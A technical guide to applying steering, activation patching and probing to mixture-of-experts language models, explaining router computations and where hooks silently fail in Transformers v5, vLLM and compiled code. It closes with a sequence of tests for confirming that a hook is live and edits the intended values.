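# Steering, patching and probing mixture-of-experts language models: how dense-model tools fail silently and how to check them

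## What a mixture-of-experts layer changes for interpretability tools

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer in which some or all layers have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single feed-forward block. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a small function called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion per token (DeepSeek, 2026).

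Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output by what happens inside the model. They often read internal values during a run, or change them and observe how the output changes. They developed the usual tools for this on dense transformers, where every token at a layer passes through the same feed-forward block. An MoE model replaces that block with an expert layer, and these layers hold most of the model's parameters. In gpt-oss-20b they hold 19.1 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

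### Steering, patching and probing

All the tools below work on activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The most commonly used activations are those in the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In gpt-oss-20b, this vector has 2,880 numbers. Experimenters access it by attaching a hook, a piece of code that runs at a chosen point of the forward pass and can read or overwrite the values there. Hooks can also save memory. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, used one to keep only about 350 token positions before a model's final projection, which cut the memory for that step from 23.3 GB to 0.3 GB.

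Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to run the model on examples that show a trait and examples that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. This assumes that the trait corresponds to a direction in activation space. *MASCing* (2026), a paper on steering MoE models, lists refusal and personality traits among the behaviours people have steered this way, and notes that the effect depends strongly on the layer and the strength.

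Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, the experimenter stores an activation while the model runs on "The capital of France is", then writes it over the corresponding activation while the model runs on "The capital of Italy is". If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched site carries information that affects the answer. How much patching can establish is unsettled even for dense models. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two dense Qwen models, patching both sites at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, measured in mean square.

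A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on stored activations to predict a label, and it does not change the model's run. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) trained probes to tell which of six reasoning behaviours (planning, checking and so on) a token belonged to. Their best residual-stream probe scored 0.658 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the six labels. Always guessing the most common label scores 0.096. A good score shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

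### One layer, step by step

Let $x$ be the residual stream for one token as it arrives at an MoE layer. The computation runs as follows.

$$u = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad z = Wu, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(z, k)$$

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}, \qquad x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(u) + \sum_{s} E_s^{\mathrm{shared}}(u)$$

The layer first divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size and applies a learned scale to each coordinate, which gives the normalised input $u$. The router, a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, turns $u$ into one score per expert, the router logits $z$. The $k$ experts with the largest logits form the routed set $S$. A softmax over those $k$ logits gives the gate weights $g_i$, which are positive and sum to one. Each selected expert $E_i$ also processes $u$, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and sums the results. If the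 model has shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router logits, the layer adds their outputs to the sum. It then adds the total to the residual stream. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) call the sequence of routed sets across layers the token's expert path.

For example, a toy layer might have four experts, $k = 2$, no shared expert, and router logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2. The router selects experts 1 and 2, which have the highest logits. The exponentials of those logits are 7.39 and 4.48, so the gate weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the layer adds $0.62\,E_1(u) + 0.38\,E_2(u)$ to the stream. Experts 3 and 4 don't run. The routing margin is the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one, here 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1.

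An edit to $x$ before the normalisation step can change the gate weights even when it has no component along any row of the router. Suppose such an edit doubles the vector's root-mean-square size. Normalisation then halves everything the router responds to, and the logits become 1.0, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.1. The same two experts run, but with gate weights of 0.56 and 0.44.

### Where models differ

Some models apply the softmax to all the logits before selecting experts, and others apply it only to the selected logits. The order doesn't change the final gate weights as long as the model rescales them to sum to one, because rescaling cancels the total that the softmax over all experts divides by. Wang and colleagues write the layer with the softmax first and a rescaling step, while gpt-oss applies the softmax after selection. The toy layer gives 0.62 and 0.38 either way. But when the softmax comes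 after selection, the model never computes probabilities for the unselected experts, so a hook can't read them and a script that uses them has to compute them from the logits.

Without rescaling, the logits of experts that did not run affect the gate weights of those that did. The toy gate weights become 0.43 and 0.26, which sum to 0.69. If expert 4's logit rises from 0.2 to 1.0, it still isn't selected, but the two gate weights fall to 0.40 and 0.24. In the rescaled layer the same change has no effect. ElKady and colleagues say that both variants are common, and that layers rescale because the output otherwise shrinks when the router's distribution is flat and the selected experts hold little of the probability. With many experts the effect is large. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the top eight experts hold 0.302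 of the probability in Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 0.182 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Papers do not always state which variant their models use. In *RARE*, a method for steering without disturbing the router, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the unrescaled formula, though gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, two of the six models they test, rescale.

DeepSeek-V4 computes its scores with the square root of the softplus, $\sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{z})}$, rather than a softmax. On the toy logits, this would give rescaled gate weights of 0.53 and 0.47. A script that assumes a softmax would run on such a model without an error but return the wrong weights.

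A router can have two kinds of bias term. One is the ordinary constant in a linear map, $z = Wu + b$. NVIDIA's *gpt oss* documentation lists bias terms in that model's linear layers, which should include the router because it is a linear projection. The other kind is meant to spread tokens evenly over the experts. DeepSeek adjusts a bias for each expert during training and uses it to select experts, but not to compute their gate weights. If expert 3 in the toy layer has a bias of 0.2, experts 1 and 3 run, with gate weights of 0.65 and 0.35 computed from their unbiased logits. With either kind of bias, a script that recomputes the routed set from the weight matrix alone can get the wrong experts.

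Shared experts make part of the layer behave like a dense one. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has one shared expert, according to Google DeepMind's model card. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that it is three times as wide as a routed expert (2,112 hidden units against 704), so with eight routed experts active, it supplies a little over a quarter of the active hidden units. Wang and colleagues omit this shared expert from their list of model designs, so anyone who copies numbers from that list will miss it. They also exclude shared experts from routing analysis because no router selects them.

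| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | Zhang and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | Athmaram and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 256 | 6 | 1 | DeepSeek |

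The models in the table differ widely in the number of possible routed sets per layer and in expert size. A Mixtral layer has 28 possible routed sets, while a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer has about 1.4 trillion. Based on the figures in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), one Mixtral expert has 176 million parameters, while one expert in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, has 6.3 million. Swapping one expert for another is therefore a much bigger change in Mixtral than in OLMoE.

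Some models also have layers without ordinary routing. DeepSeek-V3 has dense feed-forward blocks in its first three layers. DeepSeek-V4 replaces them with MoE layers that use hash routing, where a fixed function of the token's ID picks the experts. Editing activations can't change which experts run in those layers, so seeing no routing change there isn't evidence that routing is robust to the edit.

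DeepSeek-V4 also departs from the equations above by having four parallel residual-stream vectors per token. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the four and writes its output back to all of them with further weights. The model computes all these weights from the current state. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports measurements at 86 sites in the Flash model, one for the attention block and one for the MoE block in each of its 43 layers. For this model, "add the vector to the residual stream" doesn't specify which of the four vectors to edit, and the edit can also change how the model mixes them.

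### Which dense-model assumptions fail

In a dense model, the same weights process every token, so averaging activations over many prompts or copying one from another run leaves the downstream weights unchanged. In an MoE model, even the same token can be processed by different weights in different contexts. Athmaram and colleagues compared three uses of the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, before a Python type, at the head of a list, and between hours and minutes. The model routed the three uses to different experts at 26 of the 32 layers the researchers steered. Patching an activation from one colon to another can therefore send it to experts that would otherwise never have received anything like it.

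People who work with dense models also expect a small edit to have a small effect. A dense feed-forward block is a continuous function, so shrinking an edit eventually shrinks what it does. Top-k selection breaks this. Take the toy layer with expert 3's logit at 1.49, just under expert 2's 1.5. An edit that raises it to 1.51 puts expert 3 in and expert 2 out. At the crossing point the two have equal logits and so the same gate weight, $g = 0.38$, and the layer's output jumps by

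$$0.38\,\bigl(E_3(u) - E_2(u)\bigr)$$

however small the edit was. If the two experts compute nearly the same thing, the jump hardly matters. If they don't, more than a third of the layer's routed output has come from a different network.

*Training-Free Halving* roughly measures how much the choice of experts matters compared with their gate weights. On Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with eight experts active in every case, setting the gate weights equal raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 34.4%. Sampling the experts raised it by 218%, and picking them at random raised it by 2,436%. These figures are preliminary, according to the paper, and random selection at every layer is a much larger change than swapping one expert near the selection cutoff. Still, they suggest that an edit that shifts only the gate weights is milder than one that changes which experts are chosen.

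Dense-model code usually has a named module for each component, and hooks attach to these modules. An expert often has no module of its own, because fast implementations compute many experts in one fused operation. Module names can also differ between frameworks. ElKady and colleagues found that the training framework DeepSpeed registers experts under its own naming scheme, which doesn't match the layout of the pretrained Hugging Face model they wanted to load.

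### Two kinds of silent failure

A wrong module name usually raises an error, which makes the problem easy to notice. Failures are harder to notice when the run finishes normally and produces a number.

In one kind of silent failure, the edit is never applied. For example, the hook may sit on a module that the fast code bypasses, or it may return a modified copy that no later computation uses. The model then produces its ordinary output, and the experimenter concludes that the direction has no effect or that the expert is unimportant. An exact match with the unedited run would reveal the failure, but if the model samples its text at random, two runs differ even without an edit.

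In the other kind of failure, the hook works and the activations change as intended, but the edit also sends some tokens to different experts. This side effect is called routing drift. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on four existing steering methods in Mixtral. The average success rate was 9.5% under free routing, where the router scores the edited activations afresh, and 51.8% under fixed routing, where the routing decisions of the unedited run are kept. Most of the loss came from the change of experts, but someone who saw only the 9.5% could reasonably blame the steering vectors. The comparison covers one model, and Mixtral has few, large experts, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

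Researchers can also make the opposite error and attribute to an edit an effect that the change of experts caused. Athmaram and colleagues changed only the router logits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, not the activations. When they pushed a colon in Python code onto the expert path of a colon in clock times, the share of digits in the generated text rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a random path. Their deliberate push was far stronger than what most steering vectors would cause by accident. But it shows that a change of experts can alter the text by itself. Under free routing, a steering experiment that records only the text cannot distinguish that effect from the effect of the vector.

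## Finding the hook points in current model code

Many researchers load open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Version 5 changed how MoE layers store and run their experts, and a single expert is usually no longer a separate module that a PyTorch hook can attach to. A script written for version 4 can run on version 5 without an error but have no effect on the model.

### One tensor in place of a list of experts

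In Qwen, Mixtral and DeepSeek models, an expert has three weight matrices and computes

$$E_i(u) = W_i^{\mathrm{down}}\bigl(\sigma(W_i^{\mathrm{gate}}u) \odot W_i^{\mathrm{up}}u\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector inside the outer brackets holds the expert's hidden units. The names in the code are easy to mix up: `gate_proj` is one of these three matrices, but the module called `gate` is the router.

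Saved model files often store each expert's weights separately. In DeepSeek-V3's files, an MoE layer has entries from `experts.0.gate_proj.weight` to `experts.255.gate_proj.weight`. Fast GPU code needs all the experts' weights in one contiguous block, according to Hugging Face's *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026), so the loader stacks them. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes the result for Mixtral as two tensors per layer, `experts.gate_up_proj` and `experts.down_proj`, each indexed by expert number along its first axis. OLMoE, Qwen3-MoE and DeepSeek-V3 are converted similarly.

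A script that hooks every module whose name contains `experts.` and a number finds no matches on the loaded model, so it attaches no hooks and the model produces its ordinary output. The mistake is easy to make because the per-expert names still appear in the downloaded files, and also in files saved from the loaded model, since saving reverses the conversion. The loader also renames Mixtral's `block_sparse_moe` to `mlp`, so a pattern with the old name fails in the same way. Writing out the full path to an expert is safer because a wrong path raises an error.

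Code that edits the weights directly also has to get the other two axes right. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, from VeOmni, a training framework built on Transformers, compares the layouts of several Qwen families. In its Qwen3-MoE code, the combined tensor's axes are expert, hidden unit and input coordinate, in that order. The last two are swapped in the saved files of Qwen3-VL, a related vision model. Slicing along the wrong axis doesn't raise an error in Python, so a script meant to select the gate half of the tensor can instead select all the hidden units and only some of the input coordinates.

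### Getting single experts back

Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)* shows how to restore one module per expert by monkey patching, which means replacing part of a library's code at run time. For Qwen2-MoE, the experimenter writes a class that holds a list of small expert modules, registers it as the replacement for `Qwen2MoeExperts`, overrides the loading rule that would stack the weights, and then loads the model. Each expert is then a separate module that accepts a hook. A hook on expert $i$ receives only the tokens routed to that expert and captures $E_i(u)$ before it is multiplied by the gate weight.

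The loop in this recipe calls every expert, including those with no tokens, so a hook on an unused expert still fires, with an empty tensor. Counting firings would make every expert look active, and averaging over an empty tensor gives NaN.

The patch matches classes by name, so one registered for `Qwen2MoeExperts` doesn't change Qwen3-MoE. Hugging Face warns that a broad name pattern can silently break a model by also replacing the outer class that contains the intended one. Until the user clears it, a registered patch also applies to every model loaded later in the session, including one meant as an unpatched baseline.

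Another route is LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking models. Its algorithms mostly need ordinary two-dimensional weights, so it unpacks the experts into separate layers, which vLLM's *Adding MoE Support* says it can do for nearly all MoE architectures in Transformers. An experimenter could use its loader, but one setting makes the tool send every token through every expert during calibration and keep only the routed outputs. In that mode, a hook on an expert would record many tokens that the router never sent there.

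Setting an expert's weights to zero, a common way to switch it off, fails if the expert has bias terms, as gpt-oss experts do. Fast implementations keep the biases separate from the weight tensors. For example, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grouped_mm* takes the bias as a separate optional argument, and NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.experts* lists a function that applies each expert's bias to the result of the multiplication. With every matrix at zero, the expert still outputs its final bias $b_i$, and the layer adds $g_i b_i$ to the residual stream of every token routed there. The experiment then measures the effect of replacing the expert's output with a constant vector, not the effect of removing the expert. Zeroing the biases too, or multiplying the expert's output by zero, avoids this.

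### What each experts backend leaves visible

Transformers 5 can run the same stacked weights in several ways, called experts backends. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes the six in the table below. It doesn't list the intermediate values, so the last column is inferred from the operations each backend merges.

| Backend | How it runs the experts | What Python code inside the backend can reach |
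|---|---|---|
| `eager` | Loops over the selected experts | Inputs, hidden units and output of one expert at a time |
| `batched_mm` | Copies the selected experts' weights for each token, then does one batched multiplication per projection | The same values for all token–expert pairs at once |
| `grouped_mm` | Sorts tokens by expert, then does one grouped multiplication per projection | The same values, in expert order instead of token order |
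| `deepgemm` | Does the grouped multiplication with specialised kernels (GPU routines) | Probably the values between the projections, in expert order |
| `deepgemm_megamoe` | Does everything from sending tokens between GPUs to the final sum in one kernel | Inputs, expert numbers, gate weights and the final sum |
| `sonicmoe` | Merges dispatch, both projections and the activation function into its own kernels | The block's inputs and its final output |

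Individual experts aren't separate modules, even with `eager`. With any of these backends, a hook on the `experts` module fires once per layer and captures the summed output of the selected experts. To access one expert's output, the experimenter has to replace the backend function, register a new one through the same interface, or use the patched class described above.

Hugging Face recommends `eager` as the reference for correctness and debugging. On the 100-billion-parameter Solar-Open model, *MoE Expert FFN Backend* (nsd9696) reports that `grouped_mm` was about four times faster than `eager` on average without compilation and up to ten times faster with it. Researchers might therefore develop an intervention on `eager` and run the full experiment on another backend, where a patch to the `eager` function has no effect.

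The backend can change in the middle of a run even if the user never changes the setting. On a GPU, a model set to `grouped_mm` switches to `batched_mm` when it starts generating token by token, because `batched_mm` is faster on small inputs. Suppose an experimenter replaces the `grouped_mm` function with one that zeroes expert 17, then gives the model a 100-token prompt and generates 50 tokens. Expert 17 is off during the first forward pass, which processes the prompt and produces the first new token. The other 49 tokens come from passes through `batched_mm`, where expert 17 works normally.

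The output will probably still differ from the baseline, because the edited pass may change the first new token and also computes the stored prompt values that later tokens attend to. So the experimenter sees a weak effect and may conclude that the expert matters a little. Measuring only the prompt's logits would show the full effect, since that needs no generation. A trial on a CPU would also look fine, because `grouped_mm` stays active there throughout. Choosing `eager` or `batched_mm` explicitly prevents the switch.

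### Return values that changed

Hooks also depend on what a module returns. In older code, shown in VeOmni's *Qwen3 MoE training guide*, the Qwen3-MoE block returned a pair, its output and the router logits. In Hugging Face's version 5 source code (2025), it returns only the output, a tensor whose first axis is the batch. An old hook that reads `output[1]` to get router logits now gets the hidden vectors of the second prompt. If the batch has only one prompt, the same line raises an error, so a one-prompt test catches the problem.

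A steering hook on a decoder layer (one attention block plus one feed-forward or MoE block) can pass a test on a single prompt and still fail on a larger batch. Older code often treated the layer's return value as a tuple with the hidden states first, and so used `output[0]`. The current convention is to return a plain tensor, as in Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, where the example model passes each layer's return value directly to the next layer. On a tensor, `output[0]` is the first prompt in the batch, so a hook that adds a steering vector to it in place steers only that prompt. In a batch of eight, the average effect falls to about an eighth of what it should be.

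The router has a less obvious version of the problem. In version 5, it returns the logits, the gate weights and the indices of the selected experts, in that order, and the block passes only the last two to the experts. A hook that adds a large number to one expert's logit in this output therefore doesn't affect the model's computation, because the router has already selected the experts. The library's own recorder also takes `router_logits` from the first position of this output, so depending on the order of the hooks, the log can contain edited logits that the model never used. Changing the selection through this module requires editing its input or weights, replacing the expert indices and gate weights together, or substituting another router class.

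Values called "logits" may already be probabilities. In Hugging Face's example of a custom router, `router_logits` holds a softmax over all experts by the time the router returns it. For the toy layer from the previous section, with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, it would hold 0.43, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.07. The gap between the second and third experts would then be about 0.025, but the true routing margin is 0.1. Taking logarithms recovers the margin, because the log-probabilities differ from the logits by the same constant for every expert. A script that applies a second softmax to these probabilities gets gate weights of 0.54 and 0.46 for the top two experts instead of 0.62 and 0.38.

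The block flattens the batch before it calls the router, so the router's input has one row per token and no separate axis for prompts. Row −1 is the last token of the last prompt. The block also passes the same tensor to the router and the experts. If a hook on the router's input returns a modified copy, the routing changes but the experts still process the original vector. An in-place edit changes the experts' input too. The right choice depends on whether the experiment is meant to change the routing alone.

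### TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp

Interpretability libraries hide some of these differences. TransformerLens used to reimplement every model in its own code, which gave uniform hooks but could introduce discrepancies with the original. Version 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which wraps the Hugging Face model and adds hooks with standard names. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures, including the Mixtral, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek families. An adapter for each architecture maps its modules onto a few general components: embedding, attention, feed-forward block, normalisation and whole layer.

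None of these components is an individual expert. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe` module, Qwen3-MoE's experts are stacked tensors, not a list of modules. The adapter can't wrap Qwen3-MoE variants in which some layers are dense, but this doesn't affect the public 30B-A3B checkpoints. The same page lists no biases on any Qwen3-MoE projection, so zeroing an expert's weights does zero its output in this model.

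The bridge had no option for spreading a model over several devices at its April 2026 release, but Larson listed this as planned work. The bridge leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas the older loader by default merged normalisation scales into neighbouring weights and centred some weights. Activations from the two loaders can therefore differ at the same hook, and a vector computed with one may be wrong for the other. A compatibility mode restores the old processing.

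nnsight lets experimenters write interventions as ordinary Python code inside a tracing block, and nnterp adds uniform names for model parts on top of it. Both work on the underlying model's modules. They can reach the router and the MoE block by name, but a stacked expert has no name to address. nnsight can also expose individual calls inside a module's forward code. That helps as long as the calculation happens in Python, but it doesn't open up a kernel that computes the whole expert layer.

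Transformers' built-in recorder can also fail silently, because it ties each recording to an exact class. According to Hugging Face, if a user builds a model by hand and swaps in a different expert class, recordings aimed at the original class capture nothing until the user calls a function that updates the recorder. Loading the model with `from_pretrained` updates the recorder automatically.

### Compiled code and inference servers

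`torch.compile` speeds up a PyTorch model by translating its Python code into optimised operations. It supports forward hooks if the user installs them before compiling and doesn't remove or alter them later. Many interpretability scripts instead attach a hook for one prompt, remove it, and attach another. `torch.compile` doesn't support this pattern, and the compiled model may ignore the new hook.

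CUDA graphs record the GPU operations of one forward pass and later replay them without running the Python code, so a hook added after the recording never runs. If a hook was present during recording, its operations are replayed with the values it had then. If the steering strength $\alpha$ was an ordinary Python number, a sweep from 1 to 10 would give ten identical outputs. *Routed Experts Replay*, from the open-source inference server vLLM, describes the same problem when recording routing. An earlier callback returned stale data on replay because it kept references to tensors from the time of recording. Its replacement writes to a permanent buffer in GPU memory, which replays correctly.

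According to vLLM, its `--enforce-eager` option turns off both compilation and CUDA graphs. Python hooks on modules then run again, but the experts still run together in fused code. The option is unrelated to the `eager` experts backend in Transformers, despite the similar name.

When vLLM runs a model through its Transformers backend, it also replaces the Hugging Face experts module with its own runner, so hooks on the original class have nothing to attach to. On some AMD systems, it can also run a shared expert as extra routed experts. A hook on the shared expert's module would then presumably not fire, even though the expert is active.

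Implementations can also use the router's outputs differently. vLLM's Qwen3-MoE code for Intel's Gaudi chips uses the first value the router returns, the logits, and discards the second. The experts module must then select the experts from those logits. Editing the logits in the router's output therefore works here, though it has no effect in Transformers. An edit to the second output, which changes the gate weights in Transformers, has no effect here.

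*vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes the limits on access as a gap in vLLM that rules out activation steering, and offers a plug-in that lets users read and change internal values through a configuration file. Users who only need to read hidden states can extract them with a feature built into vLLM since version 0.18.0 (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*). Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares this feature with the project's own tool on Qwen3-4B, a dense model. vLLM's extraction returned 37 tensors per request, all hidden states, while the DMX tool fired about 438 hooks per forward pass, including hooks at the inputs and outputs of feed-forward blocks. Neither figure covers router logits or individual experts, because Qwen3-4B doesn't have them.

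### Recorded routing and its gaps

vLLM can return the routed set for every token at every MoE layer. On the configurations its developers tested, this lowered throughput by about 2%. It returns expert numbers only, with no logits or gate weights, so it can show that an intervention changed the selection but not how close a token was to changing it.

vLLM's routing recordings have gaps that are easy to misread. If vLLM reuses stored results for the start of a prompt, it marks those positions with −1. In Python, an index of −1 means the last item, so a script that counts how often each expert ran would count all those positions toward the last expert. vLLM also leaves unused slots in the recording buffer at zero, which is the number of a real expert. If the server interrupts a request and resumes it later, the routing data for that request comes back empty, with no other warning.

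Hugging Face's recipe for replaying such recordings in Transformers keeps the recorded experts but recomputes their gate weights from the current activations. This is weaker than fixed routing, which holds both constant. The recipe also assumes one array covering the whole sequence, whereas vLLM's documentation describes separate arrays for the prompt and the generated text. If someone passes only the generated-text array, with 50 rows, to a model running on all 150 tokens, the recipe won't detect the mismatch, because it checks the number of layers but not the number of rows. With the looping expert code from the same page, the first 50 prompt tokens would go to the experts recorded for the generated tokens, and the other 100 tokens would get no output from routed experts, without the code raising an error.

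### Experts split across devices

Large MoE models often don't fit on one GPU. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of the experts and computes their share of the output, and the system adds the shares. If 128 experts are split evenly over four GPUs, each holds 32, and the code has to convert the router's expert numbers to local ones. Expert 40 becomes local expert 8 on the second GPU. A script that runs on all four GPUs and zeroes local expert 8 would disable experts 8, 40, 72 and 104.

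A hook that runs before the system adds the GPUs' shares captures only the output of the experts on its own GPU, which is zero for tokens that use none of them. If a steering vector is added on each of the four GPUs at this point, it is counted four times in the total, so the effective strength is $4\alpha$. Tensor parallelism can cause similar problems because it splits the weight matrices across GPUs. In Hugging Face's example with two GPUs, each holds half of the gate matrix and the matching half of the up matrix, so hidden unit numbers are also local to each GPU.

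Upgrading transformers can introduce these failures into a script that used to work. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), some models kept all their experts on every GPU until version 5.21.0 (October 2026). Since that version, every built-in parallel plan for an MoE model has split the experts across GPUs.

### The hook sites

The table lists the sites for Qwen3-MoE in Transformers 5 in the order the model computes them. "MoE block" means the module `mlp`, which contains the router and the experts. Other models use different names, and if a model has a shared expert, the block also adds that expert's output to the sum. The next section describes tests that expose these failures, and the section on steering explains which site to choose.

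| Site | Where to attach | What it captures | How it can fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the MoE block, $x$ | Input of `post_attention_layernorm` | The vector after attention, before normalisation | A returned copy changes what the block reads, but the residual connection carries the old vector past it |
| Router input, $u$ | Input of `mlp.gate` | The normalised vector, one row per token | An in-place edit also changes the experts' input; row numbers run across prompts |
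| Router logits, $z$ | First output of `mlp.gate` | One score per expert, possibly after a softmax | The block ignores edits made here |
| Gate weights, $g_i$ | Second output of `mlp.gate`; the third holds the expert numbers | The factors for the selected experts | Editing the weights alone leaves the same experts selected |
| Single expert output, $E_i(u)$ | No module by default; needs a patched experts class or a custom backend | One expert's output before its gate weight | The name pattern matches nothing, or the backend changes during generation |
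| Summed block output | Output of `mlp` | What the block adds to the residual stream | `output[0]` is the first prompt; with split experts, a hook placed before the final sum gets only part of it |
| Residual stream after the layer, $x'$ | Output of the decoder layer | The vector the next layer receives | `output[0]` steers one prompt; a compiled model may skip a late hook |

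## Checking that a hook is live and does what it should

A few quick tests before the real experiment catch most of the failures described above. The table lists the tests in the order to run them, since later tests build on earlier ones. For example, if the logged set of routed experts is wrong, an output rebuilt from those experts will be wrong too.

| Test | Expected result | Faults it exposes |
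|---|---|---|
| Count the hook's calls at each layer and in each forward pass | One call per layer per pass | The name pattern matched nothing; compiled code skips the hook; the backend changed |
| Return the activation unchanged | The same logits as without the hook | The hook changes the number format, shape or return type |
| Replace the activation with zeros | The logits move clearly, from the edited position onwards | Later code never reads the edited value; the edit reaches only one prompt or the wrong row |
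| Recompute the routed set from the router weights | The same experts as in the log, except at near-ties | A missing bias; probabilities logged as logits; rows or layers out of step |
| Rebuild the block's output from gate weights, expert outputs and any shared expert | A match within rounding | Wrong gate weights; a forgotten shared expert; weights sliced along the wrong axis; a partial sum from one GPU |
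| Repeat for generated tokens, every sequence in a batch and every backend used | The same results each time | Faults that a single prompt on a single backend hides |

### Counting calls

Generating 50 tokens takes 50 forward passes, the first of which processes the whole prompt, so hooks on all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B should fire 2,400 times in total. Logging the number of rows also helps. With one 100-token prompt, each layer should receive 100 rows in the first pass and one row in each of the other 49, or 149 in total. If a server splits the prompt into chunks, the number of calls rises but the total number of rows stays the same.

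A counter written in Python stops increasing when a server replays a CUDA graph, even if the recorded edit still runs on the GPU. This matters for tools that build their edits into the graph, as the plug-in described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does by default. The plug-in's ordinary PyTorch hooks run only in eager mode. *PreFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method that edits only the prompt's activations, writes a mask of the positions to edit into a fixed GPU buffer before each pass, and the compiled code reads it from there. For edits like these, the counter should also be in GPU memory, and the recorded operations should increase it.

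A GPU trace gives an independent check. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) counted 235 forward calls in Python for one request and found 235 embedding operations in the trace.

### Returning the activation unchanged, then zeros

The best way to test that a hook can leave activations unchanged is to run the real editing code with the steering strength set to zero. This would reveal, for example, that a steering vector stored in 32-bit precision converts the activations it touches to 32 bits. A hook that returns nothing would pass the test without running the editing code.

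A do-nothing hook should normally leave the logits exactly the same, because repeated runs on the same machine with the same inputs usually match. But a correct hook can change them slightly. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, placed read-only hooks throughout Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model, in vLLM. Most left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on the attention queries and keys changed it in bf16, the 16-bit format most models run in. The compiler normally merges the operations around those points, and a hook forces it to round the value and write it to memory in between. The difference disappeared in 32-bit precision. So if the logits differ in bf16, repeating the test in 32 bits helps separate this harmless effect from a bug. If the effect is harmless, the experiment's baseline should be the run with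 the do-nothing hook.

A dead hook also passes this test, so the zero test has to follow. Zeroing the activation at one position should change the logits there and usually at later positions, but not at earlier ones, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A change at an earlier position, or in another prompt of the batch, means the hook edited the wrong row.

The zero test can still pass when the hook edits the wrong quantity. vLLM keeps the residual stream as two tensors, the latest block's output and the running sum before it. Zeroing only the block's output changes the logits but leaves most of the residual stream intact. *VERS* (2026), a steering method that runs inside vLLM, therefore edits the sum of the two, and its audits confirm that the edits are applied to eligible tokens. To check that the hook edits the right quantity, the experimenter can add a known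 vector and verify that the full residual stream just after the hook has changed by that vector, up to rounding.

nnterp runs some of these checks automatically when it loads a model. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, lists four: outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to one, interventions affect the output, and skipping a layer preserves causality. They caught a change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, when Qwen and Llama layers began to return tensors instead of tuples. The same change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks, not guarantees, and none of the four concerns routing.

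### A hook that works only on the prompt

The pseudocode below runs the tests for one hook site. In Transformers, `set_backend` corresponds to `set_experts_implementation()`, which, according to Hugging Face, switches the experts backend without reloading the model.

```
tokens = generate(prompts)            # unedited; fed back in every run below
for backend in backends_used:
    set_backend(backend)
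    base  = run(tokens)               # one prompt pass, then one pass per token
    floor = max_diff(base, run(tokens))
    for p in passes:
        assert every layer was called once in p
        same = run(tokens, edit=add_zero_vector, only_in=p)
        zero = run(tokens, edit=set_to_zero,     only_in=p)
        assert max_diff(base, same) <= floor
        for s in sequences:
            assert diff(base, zero, sequence=s, step=p) > floor

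    routed, weights = top_k(router(u))        # u: logged router input
    assert routed == logged_routed            # except at near-ties
    rebuilt = sum(weights[i] * expert[i](u) for i in routed) + shared(u)
    assert rebuilt is close to logged_block_output
```

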